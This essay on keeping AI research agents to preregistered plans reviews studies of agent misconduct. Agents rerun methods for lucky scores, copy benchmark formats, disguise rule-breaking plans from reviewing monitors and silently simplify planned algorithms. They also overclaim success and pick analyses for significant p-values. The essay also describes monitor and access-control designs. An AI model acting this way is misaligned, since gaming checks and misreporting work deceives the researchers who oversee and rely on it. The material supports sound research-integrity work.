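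Waks and Glocker assume that logged observations arrive by a route the agent can't rewrite, so the agent should not write the only record of its own work. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a system with this separation in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*. Its agents look for better ways to choose and order training data. They propose a strategy, and a separate program runs it under fixed settings and returns records that the agents cannot alter. If a machine fails, the program reruns the frozen command and keeps the record of the failed attempt.

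Held-out data also need access controls. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that train small language models to behave better. The held-out questions are stored under a separate user account from the agents', and operating system permissions allow only the evaluation program to read them. The agents leave a trained model in a folder, and the evaluator returns total scores without showing them any of the questions. With this setup, the researcher in the caving experiment would never have to give the agent her test file, even after training.

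Scores alone can leak information if an agent sees enough of them. In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, agents searched for the best training examples for mathematics, guided by the model's score on 30 competition problems. The score was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries. Averaged over three searches, it rose from 47.8% to 54.4% during the later part of the search. On 30 problems from another year, which the agents never saw, the average peaked at 46.7% and ended at 41.1%. That drop is fewer than two problems, so it could be noise, but overfitting to the problems that guided the search would also explain it. If a held-out result influences a later revision, Ding and colleagues require new held-out data for that revision.

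### Interpreting results without knowing the prediction

Someone who knows which result the researcher hopes for may read an ambiguous log as supporting that result. Ding and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing the work among several agents. The Coordinator writes a plan that states a hypothesis, the expected observations and the conditions for rejecting the hypothesis. The Builder writes the code. After the experiment, the Analyzer receives the executed code, the training records and the model's answers, but not the plan, the prediction or any notes from earlier experiments.

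The Analyzer sets the instructions for reviewing individual training examples and answers. The system freezes these instructions before a smaller model carries out the review, and the Analyzer writes its interpretation only after the review. Another agent, the Plan Summarizer, compares the interpretation with the frozen prediction. The system records separately whether the code carried out the planned strategy, whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, and whether the result is the best so far. Of these three judgements, only the one about the hypothesis comes from a language model.

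One of the plans for programming tasks shows why a frozen prediction is useful. The Coordinator proposed using an AI judge to find invalid training examples and replace them with valid ones. The share of tasks that the trained model solved at least once in three tries rose from 42.1% to 42.6%. However, the average share of correct answers fell from 29.8% to 28.8%, which broke a condition in the plan. The judge had also passed thousands of examples and failed none, so the rule had nothing to replace. An agent free to choose its criterion after seeing the results could have reported the 0.5-point rise as a small success.

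The blinding depends on giving the Analyzer a limited set of files and telling it to use nothing else, which is a weaker barrier than separate user accounts. The Analyzer can also guess a hypothesis from the code. If the code removes repetitive training examples, for instance, the Analyzer can infer that somebody probably expected repetition to do harm.

Ding and colleagues did not measure what blinding contributes, because none of the four simpler arrangements they tested kept the Analyzer and told it the prediction. Two dropped the Analyzer together with the record-by-record review and the written summaries, and another merged planning, coding and analysis into a single agent. The full system averaged 65.6% on four held-out mathematics benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for the best of the simpler arrangements. Each figure comes from the best of three attempts.

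Blinding would still be worth trying in the caving experiment because it takes little effort. The researcher could relabel the arms A and B before passing the answers to the interpreter. A program applies the decision rule, so blinding wouldn't affect the verdict, but it could help with questions the program can't settle, such as whether a crash was really a machine fault. An interpreter who hasn't seen the plan can't notice departures from it, so someone else has to check for them.

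### Method papers frozen before training

Chen and colleagues combine several of these measures and also check whether the code matches the text. They study ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and deferring to users' beliefs. For each kind, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents test training methods on a small open model, training it for about 30 minutes per method on a single graphics processor.

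Humans fixed the tests and the scoring in advance. The agents know which benchmarks they are trying to improve but don't see the test questions. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained model scores 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero. The evaluator also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

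Before training, the agent writes a short paper without results. It covers the motivation, at least five earlier works, the training objective, the data and how the agent will construct it, and the training settings. The agent must also declare whether it used other models or any benchmark data. One of these papers is about a problem close to caving. The target model answers a question, and a scripted user replies, "Are you sure?" The model then writes one reply that keeps its answer and another that gives in, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The agent predicts that the effect will carry over to questions the model hasn't seen. The system freezes the paper under a permanent identifier before anyone has a score, and later posts the same text with the result, so the agent can't adjust its reasoning to fit the result.

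In this system, the AI agents write the plans. Humans chose the problem, the benchmarks and the rules, and the agents chose what to try, except in some additional runs that started from a human researcher's idea. The frozen paper prevents an agent from changing its account later, but no person judged beforehand whether the experiment was well designed. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in the main runs, far more than a small team could review. The papers also describe only a method, with no decision rule of their own and no list of runs.

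Two AI monitors examine each method before training. One, also running Claude Opus 4.8, enforces the rules by reading the code. It rejects a method that uses benchmark data, trains on text written by the agent or another advanced model, or uses a larger model to generate data. The other compares the paper with the code. It rejects the method if the code does something materially different, or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the work. If the agent edits the code after approval, the monitors have to approve it again, and the evaluator won't score anything they haven't approved.

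The comparison between paper and code addresses the question that hashes leave open, but it gives a judgement instead of a proof. Chen and colleagues don't report, in the main text or the appendices, how often any of their monitors approved code that departed from the paper or rejected honest work. They also acknowledge that gaps between paper and code may remain. Their analysis of how much training data the methods used relies on figures from the papers, and they warn that the code may have loaded a different amount.

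The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the best method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark.

After the runs, a further monitor searched the complete records for cheating, including the agents' written reasoning. It split each record into chunks, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated every chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (cheating that the agent carried out). A single rating of 4 or more was enough to flag the whole record, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed it in full. This process identified 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. Some fell into more than one category:

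- In 26 cases, the agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its proposal, by disguising a plan that broke the rules.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its kind of misbehaviour, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. Chen and colleagues selected none of the 39 as a final method.

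Tying approval to exact code does not prevent the most common kind of cheating, which is rerunning an unchanged method, because the agent is still running approved code. A run list would prevent this by fixing the number of attempts. Misleading the reviewer is harder to prevent when the same agent writes both the paper and the code, because it can make the two agree while concealing the purpose of the training data in both.

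The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Without the monitor's error rate, we cannot estimate how much it missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

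## How AI agents depart from the plans they are given

People who write their own plans often depart from them without telling their readers. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between early 2015 and late 2017. Of the 38 plans, 11 were hard to find or lacked basic details, so they compared only the other 27 with the published studies. Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

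These figures probably understate the problem, because Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation when a plan was vague and the article was precise but compatible with it. But they also counted very small departures. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and disclosed the error.

Later work on larger samples has found similar results. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker and Bakker, 2024), which covers 300 studies, reports that undisclosed deviations are frequent. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis in which only 15 of 92 preregistered studies fully followed their plans.

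Clinical trials have stricter rules, but their reports also differ from their plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of these, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also reported outcomes that were not in their plans, declaring only about one in seven of these as new and leaving 365 undeclared.

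An agent could therefore depart from its plan fairly often and still do no worse than human researchers. The studies of agents below count different things, such as cheating or false findings, so their rates can't be compared directly with the rates for humans. Agents also depart from plans for some reasons that people rarely have.

### Four attempts to automate a machine learning paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a research idea to a finished paper with little human help; three failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas from pairs of published papers, turned them into hypotheses and wrote step-by-step plans. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did most of the coding and ran the experiments, and Gemini then judged the results against the hypotheses. Trehan and Chopra chose which ideas to pursue and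 ended most of the failed experiments themselves.

| Idea | What happened to the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teach AI players of a card game to interpret an unfamiliar partner's signals | The code was a simplified prototype, and the model kept returning to an outdated library | Failed during execution |
| Train a planner together with its model of the environment | The agent replaced the planned search method with a simpler one | Failed at evaluation |
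| Train a model of an environment to match how another AI model perceives images, instead of matching pixels | The agent rebuilt the comparison method with errors | Failed at evaluation |
| Detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from inconsistent answers | The method didn't work, so the system changed the research question | Paper accepted |

The plan for the second attempt combined a world model, which is a learned simulation of an environment, with a tree search that looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. It called for training the two together so that planning errors would improve the world model. But the planner could handle only one situation at a time, while the training loop passed it whole batches. After an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its steps and was running into the cloud service's time limits.

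Claude Code rewrote the training script to use an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It could have repaired the batching or asked for more time instead. It wrote in its notes that the rewrite kept the project's core idea of joint training and was "vastly more efficient". But the rewrite left out the tree search, which was the other half of the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. In their experience, the agent tended to treat a long running time as an error and fix it by building something simpler.

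Gemini detected the substitution when it evaluated the output. It reported that the name "Stochastic-DTS", for differentiable tree search, no longer described the algorithm, and recommended disclosing the change. It also found a separate problem with the test, a simple game about crossing a frozen lake. Both the new system and the baseline avoided every catastrophe, so the results showed no difference between them. The agent had also run only one seed. Even if it had followed the plan exactly, the experiment would have produced little evidence.

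The fourth attempt began with the hypothesis that a jailbreak makes a model's answers inconsistent. When the first test failed, the system wrote new hypotheses about why the method fails, including that well-aligned models refuse in nearly identical words. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required first authors to be AI systems. Trehan and Chopra had picked this idea because it looked feasible, and it needed data analysis rather than a complicated new architecture, so its success is weak evidence that agents can keep to a difficult plan.

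Four attempts are too few to estimate how common these failures are, and Trehan and Chopra did not try to count them. The coding models also date from 2025.

### Familiar tools, forgotten settings and mixed versions

In the first attempt, which used the card game Hanabi, the model kept installing a well-known but unmaintained Hanabi library, despite repeated failures and instructions to use an alternative. When an unrelated error came up later, the model wrongly blamed the replacement and reinstalled the old library. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to training data, in which the old library presumably appears far more often than its replacement.

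A wrong assumption about a dataset may go unnoticed, whereas a wrong library usually causes a visible error. In the jailbreak study, some test prompts came with a separate field of context, which the agent at first left out because it loaded only the standard columns. A program can run on such incomplete prompts without errors and produce believable numbers. In the caving experiment, an agent might replace the researcher's file of ordinary dialogues with a popular public dataset of conversations. The training would run normally, but the control arm would no longer match the treatment arm in length.

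A vague instruction can also lead an agent back to familiar tools. In the third attempt, the prompt mentioned "modern ML practices", and the agent took this as a reason to rebuild the comparison method in PyTorch, a popular software library, instead of the older TensorFlow library used in the original. The new version passed dummy rewards of zero to the part of the system that was supposed to learn from rewards. It performed 95% below published results, so any comparison with it was meaningless.

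Agents also depart from the plan in long sessions because they lose track of earlier decisions. Claude Code would choose its own training settings while writing code instead of looking them up in the plan, so the people supervising it were unsure of an experiment's conditions. Trehan and Chopra put the settings in a single configuration file and added a reminder to every task. This helped, though the agent still sometimes ignored its instructions. When it wrote up a project, it relied on recent files rather than the original idea and hypotheses, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no stated motivation.

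An agent that relies on whichever file it read last could also combine results from different versions of a plan. Suppose that after eight runs per arm, the researcher approves an amendment to the caving plan under which refusals no longer count as caving. If the agent applies the new rule only to the remaining runs, each average will mix two measures, even though every run followed the plan in force at the time. Human researchers have created similar confusion. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude two studies because each had several versions and partial updates of its plan, and it was unclear which was final.

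### Serving the score instead of the aim

An agent may also raise its assigned score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave agents 48 published machine learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to improve on each paper's main result. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, both released in 2025, and had 6 or 12 hours per attempt.

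Several layers of checks looked for what Moukpe and colleagues call specification gaming. A program searched the code for results the agent had typed in instead of computing, and looked for evidence of real training, such as saved models and a falling loss. A language model then read the full record of the run, including commands and timestamps.

With a standard scaffold (the software that organises a model's work), the checks flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. The figures for GPT-5 were 10.9% and 9.4%. 24.5% of Claude's six-hour runs beat the published result, a smaller share than the checks flagged.

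The checks flagged no runs by either model with the second scaffold, which lets the agent explore several solutions, return to earlier ones and analyse its failures. GPT-5 also succeeded in 33.9% of six-hour runs with this scaffold, compared with 9.4% with the first. Perhaps an agent has less reason to fake a result when it has other approaches left to try, but Moukpe and colleagues did not test which feature made the difference. They also did not measure how often their checks missed gaming or flagged honest work, so the true rate of gaming with the second scaffold may not be zero.

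These agents had a target to beat and could choose their own method, which is nearly the opposite of following a fixed plan. A plan whose decision rule accepts failure as a valid result removes some of the pressure to succeed, but not all of it if the agent expects the researcher to be happier with a success. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues studied tried to raise their score even when they had a frozen method paper.

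An agent could also depart from a plan deliberately to sabotage the research, and it would then have a reason to make its records look as though it had followed the plan.

### How often agents report effects that aren't there

Trehan and Chopra found that models consistently reported success despite clear failures, partly because the model evaluating an experiment often read the coding agent's summary instead of the raw logs. In paper drafts, Claude Code would call the work the first of its kind or claim "seminal contributions" regardless of the results. They did not measure how often this happened, which is hard to do when nobody knows the correct conclusion.

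Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, got around this difficulty by simulating a randomised trial in which the correct conclusion was that the treatment had no effect on any outcome. The treatment was an employment support programme, and the trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at 6 and 12 months. The agents were given a description of the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the control variables. They were also asked to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

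A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results far more often, as the first column of figures below shows. The other column comes from a separate experiment on minimum wages, described later.

| Model | Significant finding on data with no effects | Selection multiplier, minimum wage data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.72 |
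| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | not tested |

An analyst who tested each of the 18 measurements once and reported the best result would find a significant one up to about 60% of the time. Opus 5.5's rate is close to that. GPT-6-Luna's rate of 98% is too high for this simple search to explain, so the model must also have been choosing among subgroups or sets of control variables.

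The agents' error came from choosing the test after seeing the data, not from writing faulty tests. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for a similar trial and ran them on thousands of new datasets that contained no effect. The programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as they should. Some agents applied a stricter threshold to compensate for running multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

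The experiment measures how these agents use the freedom that a vague plan leaves them. They were not breaking a plan, because nobody had given them a fixed analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that specifying the whole analysis in advance would prevent this kind of selection, but would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### Measuring selection by rerunning the agent

Nobody can erase a human analyst's memory and ask her to start again with slightly different data. With an agent this is easy, and Gunsilius and colleagues use it to estimate how strongly the results influenced the choice of analysis. They first run the agent's final program on many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported, and unfavourable ones. Then they reset the agent, give it one subsample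 as though it were the whole dataset, and see whether it chooses the same analysis again. If a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which it does so, and a₀ is the share of unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

The correction leaves the p-value the same if the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, and otherwise raises or lowers it. The selection multiplier is the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original.

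In one test, GPT-6-Luna received survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank to lead with the most compelling finding. It ran the same regression on six outcomes. All six estimates were negative, the opposite of what the think tank would have wanted. The agent picked the question about government responsibility for the unemployed because, as it wrote in its log, "it has the clearest negative estimate". Earlier in the log, it had called the comparison a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

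The reported p-value was 0.0123. On reruns, the agent chose the same analysis for 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. Correcting for this selection multiplies the p-value by 2.42, to about 0.030, which is still significant at the 5% level. Selection had therefore exaggerated the evidence but did not account for all of it. The agent's own explanation of its choice did not reliably describe what it had done.

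This method needs hundreds of reruns and works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often. In the caving experiment, the researcher could rerun only the statistical analysis, which takes minutes. Rerunning the whole experiment hundreds of times would be impractical, since each rerun would mean training 24 models.

### Whether agents bend results in a requested direction

An agent may look for the result its client wants rather than for any significant result. Miao and colleagues found that coding agents told to adopt a political persona produced estimates that matched it. Gunsilius and colleagues later repeated the experiment with three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found that immigration significantly reduces support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found that immigration significantly increases it.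 With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found only a small effect in models released between those two generations. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5) each tested a hypothesis about immigration 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt that contained a researcher's biased expectation. With the biased prompt, the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

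So recent models seem harder to push towards a particular political conclusion. But GPT-6-Luna, which ignored its persona, found a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets with no real effect when it was merely asked for a compelling finding.

The minimum wage experiment shows how much the behaviour depends on the task. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a famous study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding they could justify. GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol chose their analysis nearly twice as often when it looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection, and in one run it declined to choose the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks" at the data. It sometimes recognised the study, but it behaved much the same when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. However, Sonnet 5.5 reported a false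 finding on 74% of the simulated datasets, so this experiment alone does not show that it can be trusted with an open-ended analysis.

### Rarer departures or less visible ones

Departures caused by a lack of skill should become less common as models improve. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the right answer from the integrity to let only the evidence decide it. The abandoned tree search began with a failure of ability, because an agent that had written the batching correctly would have had less reason to simplify. Newer agents get stuck less often. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 completed 93.4% of the tasks in reproducing results from 54 papers, and rebuilt the original code without help where necessary. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex completed 62.1%. But a skilful repair is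 still a deviation if the plan didn't allow for it and nobody approved it.

The evidence on whether stronger models report results more honestly is mixed. On the data with no effects, Opus 5.5 reported fewer false findings than the smaller Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.1-Sol reported fewer than GPT-6-Luna. On the minimum wage data, however, the stronger GPT model showed slightly more selection. The set-up can matter as much as the model. In DeltaML-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 gamed a third of its six-hour runs with one scaffold, while the checks found no gaming with another. Gunsilius and colleagues cite research in which most findings about language models disappeared or weakened within 15 months, so these rates may soon be out of date.

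The evidence is better that the remaining departures are harder to see. The swapped tree search was easy to see because the algorithm no longer matched its name. In the minimum wage experiment, by contrast, AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses methodologically sound. The comparable figure in Miao and colleagues' earlier study was 86%. Yet the agents were 2 to 12.6 times as likely to choose a given measure of employment, or a given way of accounting for restaurant chains, when it produced the most significant result.

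A reviewer who reads one of these analyses will find nothing wrong, because each choice is reasonable and the code is correct. To detect the selection, someone has to rerun the agent many times, read the log of everything it tried, or compare the analysis with a plan that named the measure in advance.

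## Changing the plan after work has begun

Suppose on Saturday, with nine of the 24 caving models trained, the researcher rereads her test file and finds ten questions with the wrong answer marked as correct. In those ten, the user's supposedly false belief is true. If she keeps to the plan, she will count a model as caving when it agrees with a user who is right, which could shift each arm's caving rate by up to 2 percentage points. If she removes the questions, she departs from the plan but measures caving more accurately.

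Removing them on Saturday can't favour either arm, because nobody has seen an answer yet. The same correction is riskier on Monday, after she has seen the results. She may believe that she would have made it anyway, but a disappointing result makes people look for faults that they would not have looked for after a pleasing one. Over many studies, mistakes that hurt a hypothesis therefore get fixed more often than mistakes that help it, even if every correction is right.

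### Reasons for a change and their risks

Other changes are needed because an assumption turns out to be false. The caving plan assumes that model M can answer the test questions correctly, since a model can't abandon a correct answer under pressure if it wouldn't have given one in the first place. The researcher can check this by asking the original model the questions without mentioning a user's belief. She learns nothing from this about the difference between the arms, so she can safely drop the questions that the model gets wrong. If she used the trained models instead, the models in the two arms might get different questions wrong, and dropping those questions could create a difference between the arms.

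A shortage of money or computing time usually has nothing to do with the results. If the cloud provider ends the rental after 18 runs, the estimate is less precise but not biased. Bias arises when someone chooses which runs to give up, or when one arm loses more runs than the other for a reason connected with the treatment.

A better idea is harder to judge, because people often can't tell where an idea came from. If the researcher reads a paper on Saturday and thinks of a better set of practice dialogues, she should test them in a new study. If she thinks of a better statistical test on Monday, the idea may have come from the results, so she can run the planned test as the main analysis and add the new one beside it. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) gives the same advice to authors whose reviewers prefer a different method.

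Changes to the plan are riskiest when an interim result prompts them. For example, an agent might stop after six runs per arm because the difference looks promising, or train more models because it looks weak.

A deviation can also make a study more convincing. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) discusses five reasons for deviating: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis (something the test takes for granted, such as the model knowing the answers). Lakens judges each deviation by its effect on the validity of the inference and on the test's severity, which is roughly how likely the test was to show that the claim was false if it was. Suppose the caving plan had mistakenly told the agent to pool all 12,000 answers, and a 7-point drop had passed the decision rule.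 If the researcher then noticed the mistake and switched to one rate per run, the result would become inconclusive. She would have made the change after seeing the result, but it would have made the test harder to pass. Switching from a two-sided test to a one-sided one after a near miss would make the test easier to pass.

Willroth and Atherton ask authors to state at which of five stages each deviation happened: before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone has access to the data, after access but before the planned results are known, or after those results are known. In the caving experiment, the agent doesn't receive the test questions until all training has ended, so nobody can see an outcome during training. That makes changes during training much easier to defend. The agent does see the training loss, though, so training is not completely separate from the results.

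### Looking at results before the end

A researcher can legitimately change a plan by following an adaptation rule she wrote beforehand or by approving an amendment when the need arises. If the change depends on interim results, she needs a rule, because without one she can't calculate the study's false positive rate.

Imagine an experiment with no real effect. The researcher divides the data collection into five equal batches, tests the accumulated data at the 5% level after each batch, and stops as soon as a test is significant. Five independent tests would give a false positive 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of the time. Her tests overlap, because each one includes all the earlier data. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the standardised results of the separate batches, the test statistic at look k is

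Zₖ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ) / √k,

and the correlation between an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k). The first two looks therefore have a correlation of about 0.71, and the last two of about 0.89. With these correlations, the chance that at least one look is significant comes to about 14%, nearly three times what she intended.

| Equally spaced looks | False positives when testing at 5% each time | Threshold at each look that keeps the total at 5% |
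|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 1.1% |

The chance of a false positive rises towards 100% if a researcher can keep adding runs and rechecking the result without limit. This matters for an agent that can start another training run with one command.

As the last column shows, using a threshold of 1.6% at each of five looks brings the total back to 5%. Medical researchers call this group-sequential testing, and Lang (2017), in *Is intermediately inspecting statistical data necessarily a bad research practice?*, recommends that other fields consider it where looking early is desirable. The thresholds don't have to be equal. Another common scheme sets a p-value threshold of about 0.000005 at the first of five looks and about 4.1% at the last. A researcher who uses it can stop early if the result is extremely strong, and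 loses very little statistical power if she continues to the end.

In the caving experiment, the researcher might look at the results after 4, 8 and 12 seeds per arm. If she used 95% intervals each time, a method that lowers caving by exactly 5 points would have a little over a 5% chance of passing her rule at some look, compared with 2.5% for a single test. Using 97.8% intervals at every look would bring the chance back to about 2.5%. The published thresholds are only approximate for so few runs, so she should try the whole procedure on artificial data first.

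Stopping early also exaggerates the measured effect. With a spread of 3 points between runs and four seeds per arm, the whole interval is above 5 only if the measured drop is more than 11 points. If the true drop is 7.5 points, every study that stops at this look will overstate it by at least 3.5. Correcting the threshold does not fix this, so the researcher needs to adjust the estimate separately.

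### Adaptive clinical trials

Drug trials have used such rules for decades, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients an inferior treatment once the evidence is clear. The most recent international text, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies to agree on common standards. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation in June 2025. The FDA (2025), the American drug regulator, issued it for comment that September, marked as not for implementation. Existing regional guidance applies until ICH agrees on a final version.

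ICH defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim data from the trial's own participants. A protocol amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after a surprising interim result does not qualify. Before the trial begins, the company running it has to specify the number and timing of the interim analyses, what may change, the rule for changing it and the statistical methods. Permitted changes include stopping early, enrolling more participants, restricting the trial to one group of patients and dropping one of several treatments. ICH warns that adjusting the sample size according to the estimated effect and then analysing the data in the ordinary way can more than double the chance of a false positive.

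The draft also advises companies to keep the number and complexity of adaptations low. In one example, a trial compares two doses and continues with whichever looks better at an interim analysis. This is reasonable if earlier trials have narrowed the choice to those two, but it does not replace the earlier trials. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies and industry groups objected to having to justify an adaptive design at all, because the effort seemed greater than for a conventional trial.

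Someone has to look at the interim data to apply the rule, and people who know how a trial is going may run it differently. ICH therefore wants an independent committee to see the results while the company, the doctors and the patients do not. But if the new sample size depends on the estimated effect, anyone who knows the rule can work out the estimated effect from the new size. ICH suggests rules with only a few possible outcomes, so that each decision could follow from a wide range of results.

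AI experiments can easily copy this separation. The researcher could have a program under a separate user account score the finished models, apply the stopping rule and send the agent only "continue" or "stop". An agent that received "continue" would learn that the evidence was not yet conclusive, but not which arm was ahead. If four models were still training when the program sent "stop", the agent should let them finish. ICH asks for the same in trials where data keep arriving after the decision to stop, and has the company report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all the data.

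Companies sometimes need to override a rule. In the two-dose trial, the interim data might show that both doses work equally well but that the higher one has an unexpected side effect. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from the rule for such a reason. If a method requires strict adherence, the protocol has to say so. Strict adherence suits most machine learning experiments better, since a program can apply the rule and no patient suffers if the rule is slightly wasteful.

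### Amendments

No rule would have covered the ten faulty test questions, because the researcher didn't know about them, so she needs an amendment. In the caving plan, the agent may draft an amendment, but only she can approve it. Journals that publish registered reports also involve outsiders. ASHA Journals' *What if I need to make unforeseen adjustments to experiments* tells authors to contact the editorial office, where senior editors may consult the reviewers who accepted the original plan. Willroth and Atherton suggest asking an independent statistician, which would also help a researcher who approves changes to her own work.

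The record of the amendment has to let a later reader judge the change without having been there. For the faulty questions, it might read:

> **Amendment 1** (Saturday, 10:40)
> **Status:** Nine of 24 runs are complete, and nobody has tested any trained model.
> **Original wording:** "The test file holds 500 questions."
> **New wording:** "The test file holds 490 questions", with a list of the ten removed
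> **Reason:** The researcher reread the file and found errors in the answer key.
> **Runs affected:** The change affects all 24 runs equally and requires no retraining.
> **Likely effect:** The results should be slightly less precise, with no advantage for either arm.
> **Approved by:** The researcher
> **Original file:** Kept in the archive

Most of these fields come from Willroth and Atherton's table for reporting deviations. The table lists the type of change, its reason and timing, the original wording, a description, and the likely impact on how readers should interpret the findings. A separate part covers "unregistered steps", where the plan left a choice open. In an example from their own work, the plan didn't say whether to treat a three-level measure of how rural a county is as a scale or as separate categories. The first author ran it as a scale before learning that the team had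 meant categories. They reported both versions, and the pattern of results was the same.

Registries handle changes differently before and after the data become available. *Update your preregistration* explains that PsychArchives, a psychology repository, issues a new version with its own time stamp and keeps the old one. At submission, authors add a separate report of their deviations. Willroth and Atherton say that researchers should not update a registration once they know the results, because the new version would look like a plan but describe what they had already done.

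Disclosure seems to do authors little harm. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 psychology editors how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average rating was 3.3 if the authors disclosed and explained the deviation, and 1.3 if a reviewer discovered it. The 34 were only a fifth of the 170 editors invited, and they may care about preregistration more than most. Developers of research agents could still learn from the comparison, because marking an agent down for every deviation it reports gives it an incentive to report fewer.

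How much an amendment weakens the claim depends on when it was made and what it changed. After Amendment 1, the researcher can still call her test confirmatory. If she had removed the questions on Monday, she would need to report the result with and without them and base the verdict on the less favourable version. If she had replaced the caving rate with another measure on Monday, the new result would be exploratory, whatever the reason for the switch. Readers learn more from the amendment record than from these labels, because neither statistical theory nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analysis (Rubin, 2025).

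### Fixing the rules and leaving the path free

Research agents are useful partly because they can react to what happens, and they would lose much of this advantage if they had to stop at every surprise. Waks and Glocker therefore freeze the adaptation policy, written as Π in their study contract, and let the agent take any path within it. The policy lists the decisions the agent may make during the work, the range of options it may search, the stopping rules, the conditions under which the run list may grow or shrink, and the changes that need fresh approval. An agent that goes beyond the policy must either obtain an amendment or start an exploratory branch, whose results can support only a weaker claim.

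In the caving experiment, the policy could let the agent choose how many graphics processors to use, when to save backups and in what order to train the 24 models, but not what learning rate to use. Two agents might then make quite different choices over the weekend and still carry out the same study.

The policy protects the result only if it is narrow. A clause such as "the agent may adjust settings to keep training stable" would cover almost anything. Even a precise list can allow too much. If the agent may choose among three learning rates and two training lengths, it can run six versions of the experiment. Choosing based on memory use or crashes unrelated to caving does no statistical harm. But if the agent can see caving rates when it chooses, the researcher is in effect running several tests and reporting the best, and has to adjust the threshold as she would for repeated looks.

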